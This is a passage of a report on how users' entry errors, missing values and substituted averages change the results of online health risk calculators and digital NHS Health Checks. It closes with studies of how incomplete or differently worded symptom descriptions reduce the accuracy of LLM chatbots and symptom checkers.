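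Bonner, Jansen and colleagues (2014), in *I Don't Believe It, But I'd Better Do Something About It*, asked 26 Australian patients to think aloud while using two heart-age calculators. Nine made at least one error in answering the questions. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in six to just over half. The researchers found errors by comparing the two sets of entries with each other and with what patients said as they typed, so they would have missed a mistake that a patient made silently both times.

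### What a form can check

Range limits are the simplest check. The Australian heart-age calculator accepted cholesterol values only between 2 and 10.5 mmol/L, so it would reject an American user's entry of 200, an ordinary result in mg/dL. A limit on weight will likewise reject 1,200 kg, but it will accept 80 kg from a man who weighs 90 kg. If he is 175 cm tall, that error lowers his BMI from 29.4 to 26.1. Range limits would miss most of the errors described so far, because a forgotten diagnosis or a blood pressure entered too low is still a plausible entry.

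Comparing fields with each other catches a few more errors. If a woman who weighs 176 pounds enters 176 in a box for kilograms, the entry may pass a range limit, because some people do weigh 176 kg. But at a height of 170 cm, that weight would give her a BMI of 61, so the form could ask her to confirm the unit. It could also query a blood pressure entry in which the diastolic number is higher than the systolic.

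Strict input limits can exclude people whose true values are extreme. Someone with an inherited cholesterol disorder and a cholesterol level of 11 mmol/L could not have entered it in the Australian calculator, and might have typed 10 instead or given up. It is better to ask users to confirm rare but possible values, then accept them. Such values may also need action in themselves. For values above 7.5 mmol/L, the calculator displayed advice to see a doctor as soon as possible.

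A unit label beside the box helps only those who read it. Showing the weight converted into other units as the user types may work better. A British user who thinks in stones may not notice that 80 kg is wrong, but may well notice that "12 stone 8" is wrong if he knows he weighs over 14 stone. This is one of the few simple ways to catch a wrong number that looks plausible. Neither the evaluations of heart-age calculators nor those of digital health checks compared forms with and without this feature, so the case for it rests on common sense, and makers should test it.

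Every field that a user may be unable to answer needs a "don't know" option. Without it, people guess or quit, and a blank answer could mean either "no" or "don't know". The option must be visible early. Some Southwark users dropped out because they took the first question about their measurements to mean that they couldn't finish without them, although the tool would have let them continue.

When a user answers "don't know", the tool usually substitutes a population average. A New Zealand calculator in the 2014 interviews showed more of the uncertainty by calculating the risk twice, once with average values and once with the higher values that one in four similar people would have. For a man of 48 who knew neither his blood pressure nor his cholesterol, the five-year risk was 3% with the average values and 5% with the higher ones. The calculator then used the higher values to estimate his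 heart age, which was 58. The other calculator left out the missing values, used his BMI instead and gave him a heart age of 52. Several participants distrusted defaults like these because they remembered a doctor telling them that their readings were normal.

Reading the entries back before giving a result should catch accidental errors. It also gives people a chance to reconsider. In the exercise study, four people who had answered no online to a question about heart or muscle and joint problems answered yes the next day, which put them in the high-risk group. Reading entries back can't correct answers that people wrongly believe are true. Only 9 participants reported high blood pressure online and 11 face to face, but the researchers measured it in 25.

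A fresh measurement is the only check that works for users with undiagnosed conditions. It takes much more effort from users, who may need a monitor, a trip to a pharmacy or a finger-prick blood test, and some will drop out. A home blood pressure reading can also be wrong if the cuff is the wrong size or the user has just climbed the stairs.

Importing values from a connected monitor or medical record removes typing errors, but a value may still be years old or belong to a relative who uses the same monitor. The form should show the date and source of each imported value and let the user correct it. The Southwark check accepted only measurements from the last six months.

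### Why records are not the answer key

Patients' own reports and their medical records each contain health details that the other lacks. Bernstein, Gilson and colleagues compared the two in *Diabetes Life Expectancy Prediction Model Inputs and Results From Patient Surveys*, using data from 75 patients in Chicago, all at least 65 years old and with type 2 diabetes. In 10 cases, the chart showed a cancer that the patient had not reported, often an old or early-stage one. Thirty-one patients reported difficulty with a physical task, such as walking a few blocks or pushing large objects, that did not appear in their chart.

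Bernstein and colleagues then put both sets of answers into a model that predicts life expectancy, which doctors can use to decide how tightly to control an older patient's blood sugar. The average scores were almost identical, but 15 of the 75 patients fell into a different class, with a different blood sugar target, depending on which set of answers was used.

Electronic health records are also less reliable for people who have trouble getting care. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared survey answers with electronic records for 134,513 participants in an American research programme. Among people who said they had high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing from the record for 47% of those who had delayed care or struggled to afford it, and for 41% of the rest. For 29 of 37 conditions, a diagnosis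 that participants reported was significantly more likely to be missing from the record in the first group.

The gaps also affected prediction. Zink and colleagues built a model that used only the records to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. It identified 66.4% of the cases among people with no access problems and 58.2% among those who struggled with costs. Adding the conditions that patients had reported themselves raised the second figure to 69.4%.

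These findings are tentative because the model's overall ranking of people in this group did not improve significantly. The records also came only from clinics in the programme, so a "missing" diagnosis may be in another clinic's files. The outcome came from the same records, so anyone who developed diabetes without being diagnosed counted as healthy. Still, a tool that imported the record and never asked the patient would probably do worst for people who rarely see a doctor, and they have the most to gain from a tool they can use at home.

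It makes sense to collect health details from both the user and their medical record, and to show the user any conflict. If the record contains a stroke but the user reports never having had one, the form can ask about that stroke and give its date. If the user reports a condition that the record lacks, the tool should keep it and mark it as reported by the user.

### The digital NHS Health Check

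England's NHS Health Check offers a useful comparison because it exists both with and without a professional to take the measurements. It is for people aged 40 to 74 and looks for early signs of heart disease, stroke, kidney disease, type 2 diabetes and dementia. In the usual version, a nurse or healthcare assistant takes the measurements in a 15 to 20 minute appointment, but digital versions have to get them another way.

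| | Southwark | Cornwall pilot | Current NHS Health Check online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and weight | User enters them, or the tool uses an average | User enters them | User measures and enters them, with waist |
| Blood pressure | Recent reading, or an average | Reading from a home monitor, pharmacy or surgery | User provides a reading |
| Cholesterol | Recent result, or an average | Finger-prick kit by post | Finger-prick kit by post |
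| When the result comes | At once | When all the measurements are in | After the laboratory has analysed the blood |

Southwark's council first built its tool for people who had ignored an invitation to the ordinary check. Stokes, in *Re-engaging digitally with non-responders*, estimated that the borough could be missing up to 1,000 people a year with a moderate or high risk of cardiovascular disease. The council later tried the tool on a wider group. In early 2023, 9,000 eligible patients received invitations at random, 6,000 to the digital check and 3,000 to a face-to-face one (Salway, Sillero-Rejon and colleagues, 2024, *A service evaluation of the uptake and effectiveness of a digital delivery*).

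Forte and colleagues report that 21% of those invited to the digital check completed it, and another 3% chose an appointment instead. Of those invited to an appointment, 11% had a check. These rates are not equivalent, because in Southwark "completed" meant reaching the results page, with or without any measurements. According to a briefing from the Health Research Authority, most people who completed the digital check received advice based on a population-level risk rating. If a woman has undetected high blood pressure, using an average value in place of her own reading underestimates her risk, and the tool cannot detect the error.

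The Cornwall pilot required measurements, and most people did not complete the check. In *Feasibility study of a digital NHS Health Check*, Gidlow, Sams and colleagues (2025) followed 2,036 people whom three general practices had invited by text message. Of these, 670 started the check and 193 (9.5% of those invited) finished every part. In the same year, about 38% of people in Cornwall invited to an in-person check had one.

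The main obstacle was providing blood pressure readings and blood samples. At least 93% of those who started answered each of the lifestyle questions, but only 344 of the 670 entered a blood pressure, and 255 of the 607 people who received a blood kit never sent back a sample. One participant pricked every finger and still could not fill the tube. Some pharmacies on the tool's list turned people away, and samples reached the laboratory too late because of postal strikes. About 30% of those invited in Cornwall would probably have counted as completing the process under Southwark's definition, so the two headline figures, 21% and 9.5%, don't show which tool was better.

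Errors also occurred after users had entered their details. Participants in Cornwall reported inaccurate results that alarmed them, and several received a link that did not work. The system for telling people that their blood test had failed also broke down, and someone who hears nothing after a health check may reasonably assume that all is well. Staff were handling parts of the process by hand, which Gidlow and colleagues identify as a source of error.

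A completion rate is also weak evidence of whether a check finds people at high risk. In Southwark, those who completed the digital version were more often white and male than those who had an appointment, and fewer of them were overweight or at raised risk of diabetes. The digital check could still find more high-risk people in total, since about twice as many of those invited had some kind of check, but it would have to measure them first. This advantage in numbers may not hold elsewhere, because only 11% attended Southwark's appointments, far below the national figure of about 39%. Gidlow and colleagues designed their study to test whether the process was workable and acceptable, not how many high-risk people it would find. Completion was lowest in the most deprived areas.

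Clinicians need to know where each value came from. A staff member in Southwark told Forte and colleagues about a patient who came in for a blood test after doing the digital check. The result had arrived without a breakdown of the inputs, so the staff member repeated the entire health check. A summary that marked each value as measured, remembered, imported or assumed might have made most of that repetition unnecessary.

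The current national version is closer to Cornwall's than to Southwark's. The NHS asks users for a blood pressure reading and a finger-prick sample, and sends a link to the results once the laboratory has analysed the blood. The government expects digital health checks to be part of its plans by 2028, although Cumbria Observatory (2026) says robust evidence on their effectiveness, fairness and value for money is still emerging. Waiting for the blood test avoids false reassurance from an average value. However, a user who never posts the sample may get no result, so the service needs a way to identify these users and offer them an appointment.

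## Working out how entry errors change the predicted risk

A wrong entry does the most harm when it changes the advice. Many wrong entries don't, because the field has little weight in the equation or the user's risk is far from any cut-off. Before release, a tool's maker can largely work out which errors would change the advice, using the equation and a realistic estimate of how wrong each entry is likely to be.

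### How an error passes through an equation

A logistic risk equation multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. The total, called the logit, is the logarithm of the odds, and a fixed formula turns it into a probability. Rosella, Corey and colleagues (2012), in *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation*, used an equation whose only input is BMI, so it is easy to follow an error through it. For men, where P is the chance of developing diabetes within ten years, the equation is:

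logit(P) = −10.4034 + 0.4202 × BMI − 0.00437 × BMI²

A man who weighs 95 kg and is 1.75 m tall has a BMI of 31.0, which gives a logit of −1.57 and a risk of 17.2%. Suppose he enters 93.3 kg and 1.775 m. Those errors are the averages that Rosella and colleagues cite from a systematic review of self-reported height and weight. If the equation expects accurate measurements, and the tool advises a blood test at a risk of 15%, the result is this:

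| What he enters | BMI | Predicted risk | Blood test advised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 kg, 1.75 m (both correct) | 31.0 | 17.2% | Yes |
| 93.3 kg, 1.75 m | 30.5 | 16.0% | Yes |
| 95 kg, 1.775 m | 30.2 | 15.4% | Yes |
| 93.3 kg, 1.775 m | 29.6 | 14.3% | No |

Neither error alone would have cost him the advice, but the two together do.

For a man of the same height who weighs 70 kg, the same errors would lower the predicted risk from 4.4% to 3.4%, and he would get the same advice. One unit of BMI changes his predicted risk by about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the heavier man. Among men 1.75 m tall who make both errors, only those who weigh about 92 to 96 kg would wrongly not be advised to have a blood test.

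A much larger error may still give a believable result. If a man who weighs 80 kg enters 176, his weight in pounds, the equation gives his risk as 33% instead of 8%. It never gives a man a risk above 43%, however heavy he is, so a check for impossible risks would not catch the mistake.

Random errors can put someone near a cut-off on either side of it. *Time Variability of C-Reactive Protein* reports that levels of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, vary within a person from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.63 mg/L. With a cut-off of 2 mg/L, anyone whose true level is between 1.47 and 2.53 mg/L has at least a 20% chance of being put in the wrong category by a single test.

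The number of people whose advice changes depends on how many are close to the cut-off. *Impact of clinical input variable uncertainties on ten-year atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk* (Gupta, Schiros and colleagues, 2016) applied the standard American heart-risk equations to 1,805 white and African American adults from a national survey. It varied age by up to a year, and blood pressure and two cholesterol values by up to 10% in either direction. About 24% of people could have crossed the 7.5% cut-off, roughly half in each direction. Among people without diabetes, the figure was 38% for African American women but 15% for African American men, most of whom had risks well above the cut-off.

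These are worst-case figures, because Gupta and colleagues used the highest and lowest risk that the errors could produce for each person. One person's errors would rarely all push the risk in the same direction by the full amount. But blood pressure entries from home can be off by more than 10%, and the analysis kept smoking and diagnoses fixed.

### The same entries on a points score

An entry error changes a points-based score only if it moves an answer into a different scoring band. FINDRISC, a Finnish diabetes risk score, has eight questions and a maximum of 26 points. A BMI below 25 scores 0, one from 25 to just under 30 scores 1, and one of 30 or more scores 3.

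The 95 kg man should get 3 points for his BMI of 31.0. The numbers he entered give a BMI of 29.6, which scores 1, so he loses two points. If his correct total is 13 and a prevention programme admits people who score 12 or more, the error lowers his total to 11 and he can't join. The 70 kg man loses no points, because his BMI scores 0 either way.

The waist question has an even larger jump. Men score 0 points below 94 cm, 3 from 94 cm and 4 from 102 cm. A man with a 95 cm waist who enters 93 cm therefore loses 3 points through a 2 cm error, and few people know their waist measurement accurately. Most small errors leave a points score unchanged, but those that cross a step change it disproportionately, so a tool's maker needs to know how many users are close to each step as well as to the final cut-off.

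### Random and systematic error across a population

Rosella and colleagues simulated how entry errors affect predictions for a whole population. They generated data for 9,177 simulated men and 10,618 simulated women, with heights and weights like those in an Ontario health survey, then added errors and compared the predictions with and without them. They ran the simulation 500 times for each size of error.

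They judged calibration with a standard test that divides people into ten groups by predicted risk and compares the predicted and observed numbers of cases in each group. The table shows the results when everyone's entry was wrong by the same amount.

| Error in every entry | Men: change in average risk (percentage points) | Men: simulations that passed | Women: change in average risk (percentage points) | Women: simulations that passed |
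|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.5 kg too low | −0.23 | 95% | −0.22 | 93% |
| Weight 1.5 kg too low | −0.69 | 73% | −0.67 | 59% |
| Weight 3 kg too low | −1.43 | 7% | −1.37 | 2% |
| Height 1.5 cm too high | −0.69 | 75% | −0.57 | 69% |
| Height 2.5 cm too high | −1.16 | 26% | −0.98 | 26% |

The men's average ten-year risk was about 9.2%, so overstating height by 2.5 cm lowers it by about an eighth. The paper's text gives a fall of only 0.86 percentage points for men who make both average errors, which is probably a mistake because the table shows a larger fall for the height error alone. The pass rates also depend on the number of people simulated, because smaller errors would fail the test in a larger sample.

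These systematic errors reduced the C-statistic by no more than 0.01, because everyone's predicted risk fell and people stayed in almost the same order. A maker who monitored only the C-statistic would therefore miss the problem.

Random error worsened both discrimination and calibration. In the most severe case, the C-statistic fell from 0.69 to 0.55 for men and from 0.72 to 0.63 for women. It fell by less than 0.02 when random error made up no more than a fifth of the variation in recorded height and weight. For men's weight, error at that one-fifth level means that about one entry in three is wrong by more than 6 kg. People usually report their own weight much more accurately than that, so random error in height and weight is probably a minor problem for this equation.

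Rosella and colleagues had expected random error to leave the average predicted risk unchanged, but the error raised the average by up to about one percentage point because of the shape of the risk curve. For example, a man with a BMI of 26 has a predicted risk of 8.1%. Entries that make his BMI three units too high give a risk of 13.1%, and entries that make it three units too low give 4.5%. The two wrong results average 8.8%, which is higher than 8.1% because the overestimate is larger than the underestimate.

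The simulations gave everyone the same systematic error, which is unrealistic. As Rosella and colleagues point out, women tend to understate their weight more than men do, and some research suggests that poorer people overstate theirs. Errors that differ between groups can change the ranking as well as the average. The equation also has only one input, and errors in an input that predicts the disease less strongly than BMI predicts diabetes might have different effects.

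Measures of accuracy for a whole group can stay the same while many individual results change. In *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases*, van Doorn, Brakenhoff and colleagues studied 2,363 Dutch patients with atrial fibrillation. They calculated a common stroke-risk score for each patient, once from the diagnosis codes in the record and once from a manual check of the whole file. The codes gave the correct total for between 41% and 85% of patients, depending on the score. Yet the C-statistic for predicting death was 0.685 with the codes and 0.682 with the checked diagnoses, and calibration was similar. These were doctors' codes, not patients' entries, but the same could happen with a home questionnaire, so the maker of a risk tool should count changed results directly.

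### Why one reassuring check is only partly reassuring

An Australian diabetes prevention programme provides a rare comparison of FINDRISC scores from people's own entries with scores from measurements. Staff at general practices invited patients aged 40 to 75 to fill in the form, and those who scored 12 or more could join. Nurses measured the people who joined within three weeks. Hernan, Philpot and colleagues (2012) checked 279 of their scores in *Recruitment into diabetes prevention programs*.

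Hernan and colleagues found errors in 90 scores (32.3%); 51 were too low and 39 too high. But only 11 of the 180 people at high risk (6.1%) had a score that put them in the moderate group. Hernan and colleagues describe the 6.1% as a conservative estimate because they ignored discrepancies of up to 2 kg or 2 cm near the category limits. They concluded that FINDRISC worked well with self-reported measurements.

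The total was wrong on 88 of the 816 forms that had one. A website would avoid these arithmetic errors by adding up the points itself.

The participants were also fairly heavy, with an average BMI of 33.8 when measured and 32.7 from their own entries. Most could therefore understate their weight by several kilograms and still get the full 3 points for BMI. The 11 misplaced people still scored at least 12, so the error didn't keep them out of the programme.

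The comparison again has verification bias, because it leaves out anyone whom entry errors wrongly made ineligible. Of the 850 people who filled in the form, 315 scored as ineligible, and nobody measured them. A man whose correct score was 13 but whose entries gave him 11 would be among the 315, and the study would have counted him as neither an error nor a missed case. If one in ten of the 315 had a correct score of 12 or more, the programme would have missed about 30 people who qualified, compared with the 11 misclassified people the study found.

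Participants with lower scores were more likely to have understated their risk, partly because understating your weight or waist lowers your score. So people who understated their risk were probably more common among those who scored below 12. A maker who repeats this study should measure a random sample of the people the tool turns away.

### Blank fields and substituted averages

Filling blank fields with averages may give nearly the right total for a population but the wrong answer for most individuals. Suppose Rosella's equation used the survey's average BMI for men, 26.1, whenever a man left his weight blank. Every such man would get a risk of 8.2%, which is less than half the 95 kg man's risk of 17.2% and almost twice the 70 kg man's 4.4%.

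Giving everyone the same BMI would make the average predicted risk slightly too low even for the whole group, in which 9.2% of the men developed diabetes during the survey. Because of the curve, heavy men raise the average risk more than slim men lower it, and using one BMI for everyone removes both effects.

Tools fill in missing entries in several ways. *The Impact and Perception of England’s Web-Based Heart Age Test* reports that the test uses UK national averages if users don't know their blood pressure or cholesterol. QRISK3, a British equation for cardiovascular risk, estimates missing blood pressure, BMI and cholesterol ratio from the person's age and sex. It treats missing smoking status as non-smoking and a missing diagnosis as no diagnosis, according to *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model*. These last two assumptions are often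 right, but when wrong they nearly always make the predicted risk too low.

Substituting average values for unknown risk factors can work well for deciding whom to assess first. Marshall (2008), in *Identification of patients for clinical risk assessment by prediction of cardiovascular risk*, tested this on 4,834 people from an English health survey. Using all their details, he calculated that 750 had a ten-year cardiovascular risk above 20%. He then estimated everyone's risk again, keeping their age, sex, diabetes status and whether they took blood pressure medicine, but replacing the other details with typical values for similar people in an earlier survey. Ranking people by these estimates gave a C-statistic of 0.933, compared with 0.892 for ranking by age alone.

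That C-statistic measures how well the shortened calculation identified people whom the full calculation put at high risk, not how well it predicted heart attacks. If a practice assessed the top tenth of people on the shortened ranking, it would find only 51% of those at high risk. Even a perfect ranking would find only 64%, because the practice would do about 483 assessments and 750 people would be at high risk. Marshall recommended the method for setting priorities, not as a substitute for assessment. A patient low on a doctor's list may still be assessed later, but a website user who gets a low risk estimate based on averages may never have her blood pressure taken.

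A tool can also switch to a simpler equation that doesn't need the missing value. Neufingerl, Cobain and Newson (2014) studied such a tool in *Web-Based Self-Assessment Health Tools*. A margarine brand promoted the tool in several countries, and all three researchers worked for Unilever, the company behind the brand. Only 173,397 of the tool's 2.7 million users gave usable values for every measurement. The researchers recalculated these users' heart age as if some values were missing, and the simpler equations overestimated it by 2.1 to 4.5 years on average. The error was largest when BMI was the only measurement left.

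These users had fewer unhealthy risk factors than the rest, and Neufingerl and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to everyone. The overestimate could be smaller in people who don't know their values, and someone with undetected high blood pressure could get a heart age that is too low. A fallback equation that overestimates heart age on average therefore isn't necessarily safe.

Almost 10% of the same tool's users were apparently 20 years old, possibly because 20 was the default age on the form. Age has a large effect on cardiovascular risk, so the age field should start empty.

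Two tools can also disagree because they handle missing values differently. Only one of the 26 patients whom Bonner and colleagues interviewed got the same heart age from the two calculators they tried. Input errors, different equations and different substitutes for missing values all contributed. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) uses the term "validation bias" for the gap between a model's performance in use and its performance in a test that handled missing data differently. Good results on complete records are therefore weak evidence about a tool that will fill in half its blood pressure values, and a maker needs to test the tool with the same substitutes it will use after release.

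### When users' entries differ from the development data

An equation's weights suit the kind of data its developers used. Random error in an input makes the link between that input and the disease look weaker, so an equation based on self-reports gives the input less weight than one based on measurements would. The lower weight is appropriate if users also enter self-reports, but the predicted risks become unreliable when users enter a different kind of data from the developers'.

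Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, showed this with simulated models with one input. They compared the C-statistic and the calibration slope in development and in use. The calibration slope is 1 if the predicted risks are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low, and a slope above 1 means that predictions are all too close to the average.

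| Entries in use, compared with development | C-statistic in development | C-statistic in use | Calibration slope in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Equally precise | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| More precise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.11 |

In the last row, more accurate entries improved the ranking but made the predicted risks wrong. A maker who adds a connected blood pressure monitor to a tool built on remembered readings may therefore need to adjust the equation. However, the simulated errors were large, and the usual errors in height and weight would have a much smaller effect.

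The effect of an entry error depends on whether the tool was developed from self-reported or measured values. Rosella's equation comes from a telephone survey in which people reported their own height and weight. If they made the average errors, the equation already accounts for them. The man who enters 93.3 kg and 1.775 m would then get roughly the right risk, and a man who measured himself carefully would get one that was too high. FINDRISC's developers used measured values, so understated entries make its scores too low.

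One remedy is to build and test the tool on self-reports. Manuel, Tuna and colleagues (2015) did this in *Predicting Stroke Risk Based on Health Behaviours*, using survey answers from 82,259 people in Ontario. Their model had a C-statistic of 0.85 for men and 0.87 for women. The predicted and observed numbers of strokes differed by more than 20% in only 2 of 67 subgroups of men and 4 of 65 subgroups of women. Results were similar in a later survey of 28,605 people.

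Age probably accounts for much of that C-statistic, since adding the other factors improved calibration more clearly than ranking. Interviewers collected the answers, and people may answer a web form differently. More importantly, a model that is right on average can still be wrong for someone who leaves out a diagnosis. In the women's model, reporting diabetes multiplies the predicted stroke rate by 1.74, so a woman who forgets to report it gets a predicted risk about 43% too low.

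Hernan and colleagues regard correcting everyone's entries by the average error as workable for estimates of whole populations, but recruitment needs accuracy for each individual. If users understate their weight by 1.7 kg on average, adding 1.7 kg to each entry would make it wrong for everyone who had just weighed themselves.

### Machine-learning models

A machine-learning model may have thousands of weights, or none that a person can interpret, so its maker has to change the inputs and see how the prediction changes. *ASD-Bench* (2026) applies this kind of test to models for autism spectrum disorder by adding random noise to their inputs. Models based on transformers, the design behind LLMs, lost about 24% of their accuracy, while some other models lost far less. AdaBoost was robust to noise but so poorly calibrated in all three patient groups that *ASD-Bench* excludes it from its list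 of viable models.

Random noise also poorly represents the errors people make on forms. People leave fields blank, forget diagnoses and understate their weight. A model that performs well under small random changes may still fail when the errors are all in the same direction.

Other researchers are trying to make the model itself account for data errors. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) notes that modern machine-learning methods have generally ignored errors in inputs. It presents a method that treats an input as an imperfect reading of a true value, and applies it to self-reported exercise. *QuAIL* (2026) presents a training method that makes a model rely less on fields known to be unreliable. The method outperformed strong alternatives on 50 datasets, but it addresses faults in the training data and does not guarantee protection against users' entry errors after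 release. A maker who uses either method still has to test the finished tool with realistic entry errors.

### A procedure for testing the effect of entry errors

Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, set out a seven-step analysis for one input that users will supply differently from the people in the test data. A maker can extend it to the whole form and add a check for each user:

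1. **Compare the sources.** For each field, write down how the development and test data recorded it and how users will supply it.
2. **Estimate the likely errors.** Use studies that compared entries with measurements in similar people. For a number, estimate both the average error and the scatter. For a yes/no question, estimate how often each answer is wrong. In the Australian survey of blood pressure, for example, about 20% of people who did not report high blood pressure had a high reading.
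3. **Add the errors to good data.** Take measured records from people like the intended users and change one field at a time, to find out which fields matter. Then change all of them together many times, drawing new errors each time. Include blank fields and the tool's own substitutes. If people who understate their weight also tend to overstate their height, the simulated errors should reflect that.
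4. **Count the changed results.** Count people who wrongly lose the advice to seek care separately from those who wrongly gain it, because the two mistakes have different consequences. Check calibration too, and repeat the counts for groups such as women, older people and people who rarely see a doctor.
5. **Check each user's result.** After release, calculate the lowest and highest risks that the user's likely errors allow. If both lead to the same advice, give it. If they don't, show the range or ask for a measurement.

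The third step may show that a field needs no further work. Luijken and colleagues tried their analysis on a model that uses age, BMI and two blood tests to predict diabetes within six years. They replaced measured BMI with simulated self-reports in data from 15,464 people in Japan. The model's ranking of people by risk hardly changed, but in extreme cases the average predicted risk was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Since that average was only around 1%, they thought the error unlikely to change any decisions. They describe the predictions as too high, which is puzzling because self-reports that understate BMI should make them too low. A tool's maker should therefore run the analysis on the tool itself and not assume that its errors will go in the same direction.

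The fifth step can also show which measurement to request. Return to the man who entered 93.3 kg and 1.775 m, and assume again that the equation expects measured values. Suppose the maker's research suggests that his true weight could be from 1 kg below his entry to 3 kg above it, and his true height from 3 cm below to 1 cm above. These are the lowest and highest risks he could have:

| What he measures | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Is the advice settled at a 15% cut-off? |
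|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0% | 18.5% | No |
| Weight only (95 kg) | 14.7% | 17.5% | No |
| Height only (1.75 m) | 15.3% | 18.1% | Yes |

In this case, the height measurement determines the advice, although most people would probably think to weigh themselves first. He can measure his height with a tape measure and a wall, and the tool can then advise the blood test without knowing his exact weight. For another user, the most useful measurement might be weight or blood pressure, so the tool should work it out each time.

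If he can't measure anything, the tool could show a range of 13% to 18.5% and give the advice for the higher figure. This would reduce false reassurance but send more people for blood tests they don't need, and the counts from the fourth step would show roughly how many. Gupta and colleagues built a calculator that displays such a range. For one man with a calculated heart risk of 5.8%, the range extended past both treatment cut-offs, from below 5% to above 7.5%. A single figure would not have shown that his risk could be on either side of each cut-off.

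A request for a measurement should include instructions, because a fresh reading can also mislead. In *Effect of blood pressure and total cholesterol measurement on risk prediction*, average systolic pressure was 140.5 mmHg on a single reading and 6.5 mmHg lower at a later examination, which followed five minutes of rest. Fewer people were also classed as at moderate or high risk at the later examination. A tool that asks for blood pressure should tell users to sit quietly for five minutes and take more than one reading. It can then use the average and narrow the range.

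## Taking symptom descriptions in the user's own words

Missing details are harder to notice in a user's own description than on a form, where a field is left blank. If a man tells a chatbot about his headache but not that it began suddenly, his message still looks complete. People may also stress the wrong symptom, ask a question that invites a particular answer, or misread a good reply. Developers can't simulate these errors by changing a number, as they can by subtracting two kilograms from every user's weight, so the most useful evidence comes from observing people using chatbots.

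### What people leave out and what they take away

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to act out ten everyday medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each group gave 600 responses.

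The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which makes it possible to see where the right answer was lost.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's replies in a chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

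On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models were less likely to name one than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high.

Part of the loss occurred because users left out facts the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with an incomplete message. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant whose scenario described gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steers the reply towards stress. With only 30 chats, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 36% to 70%.

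The rest of the loss came after the model replied. Roughly half of the chats that mentioned a relevant condition did not lead to a correct final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per chat on average, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Participants were poor at picking out the correct ones, since 39% of the conditions they listed were correct.

Naming the condition is also not enough for triage. Even when given every fact, the models alone chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases. No group using a model got above 44.2%, which was no better than the control group, and people in all four groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

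The study used 2024 models and people role-playing patients. Current chatbots may ask better questions. A real patient with gallstones can say where it hurts without consulting a script, but may be in too much pain to type a careful message. The study is therefore strong evidence that a model can have the relevant information without the user getting it, but only weak evidence of how often this happens with chatbots today.

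Two kinds of test that didn't involve real users failed to predict the trouble those users had. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. They then had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 simulated chats. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios. Their answers also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

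### The same case in different hands

Rule-based symptom checkers have a similar problem, because users must decide which symptom to enter first. In *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had three people without medical training enter the same 114 written cases in a checker made by Healthily, a company that took part in the study. All three chose the same main complaint, allowing for synonyms, in only 21 cases, and received the same triage advice in 48 (42%).

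When the researchers specified the main complaint and gave strict rules for answering the other questions, all three testers received the same advice in 64% of cases. The remaining differences came partly from mistakes, such as missing a symptom or entering the wrong duration. When the first three testers repeated the test about six months later, each got the same advice as before in only 50% to 60% of cases, although software updates may explain some of the changes.

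There is less evidence on how experts and laypeople compare. In *Accuracy of a Chatbot (Ada) in the Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, Jungmann, Klan and colleagues (2019) asked two psychotherapists, two psychology students and two laypeople to enter 20 cases into the symptom checker Ada. Overall, Ada's results agreed moderately well with the correct diagnoses (a kappa of 0.64). *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* cites the same experiment as showing that laypeople's entries were unreliable, but two laypeople are too few to represent the public.

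Many accuracy figures come from cases entered by experts. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used physicians to enter its cases, and acknowledges that they are more likely than patients to interpret a case correctly and may understand the terminology better. Its results therefore describe how the software performs when experts use it. A tool's maker should check who entered the cases before relying on any published sensitivity figure.

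Ease-of-use ratings don't show whether people can use a tool without help. In *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*, 437 patients entered their own symptoms, and 88% rated Ada easy or very easy to use. Yet 26% had asked the study staff for help with it, which people using it at home could not do.

### Typing errors, tone and leading questions

An LLM's advice can also change when the medical facts stay the same. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages in nine ways and compared four models' advice before and after. The table shows how four of these changes affected advice about whether to manage the problem at home.

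| Change to the message | Increase in changed advice (percentage points) | Increase in shifts towards less care (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| More emotional or colloquial language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| More hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (could be chance) |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |

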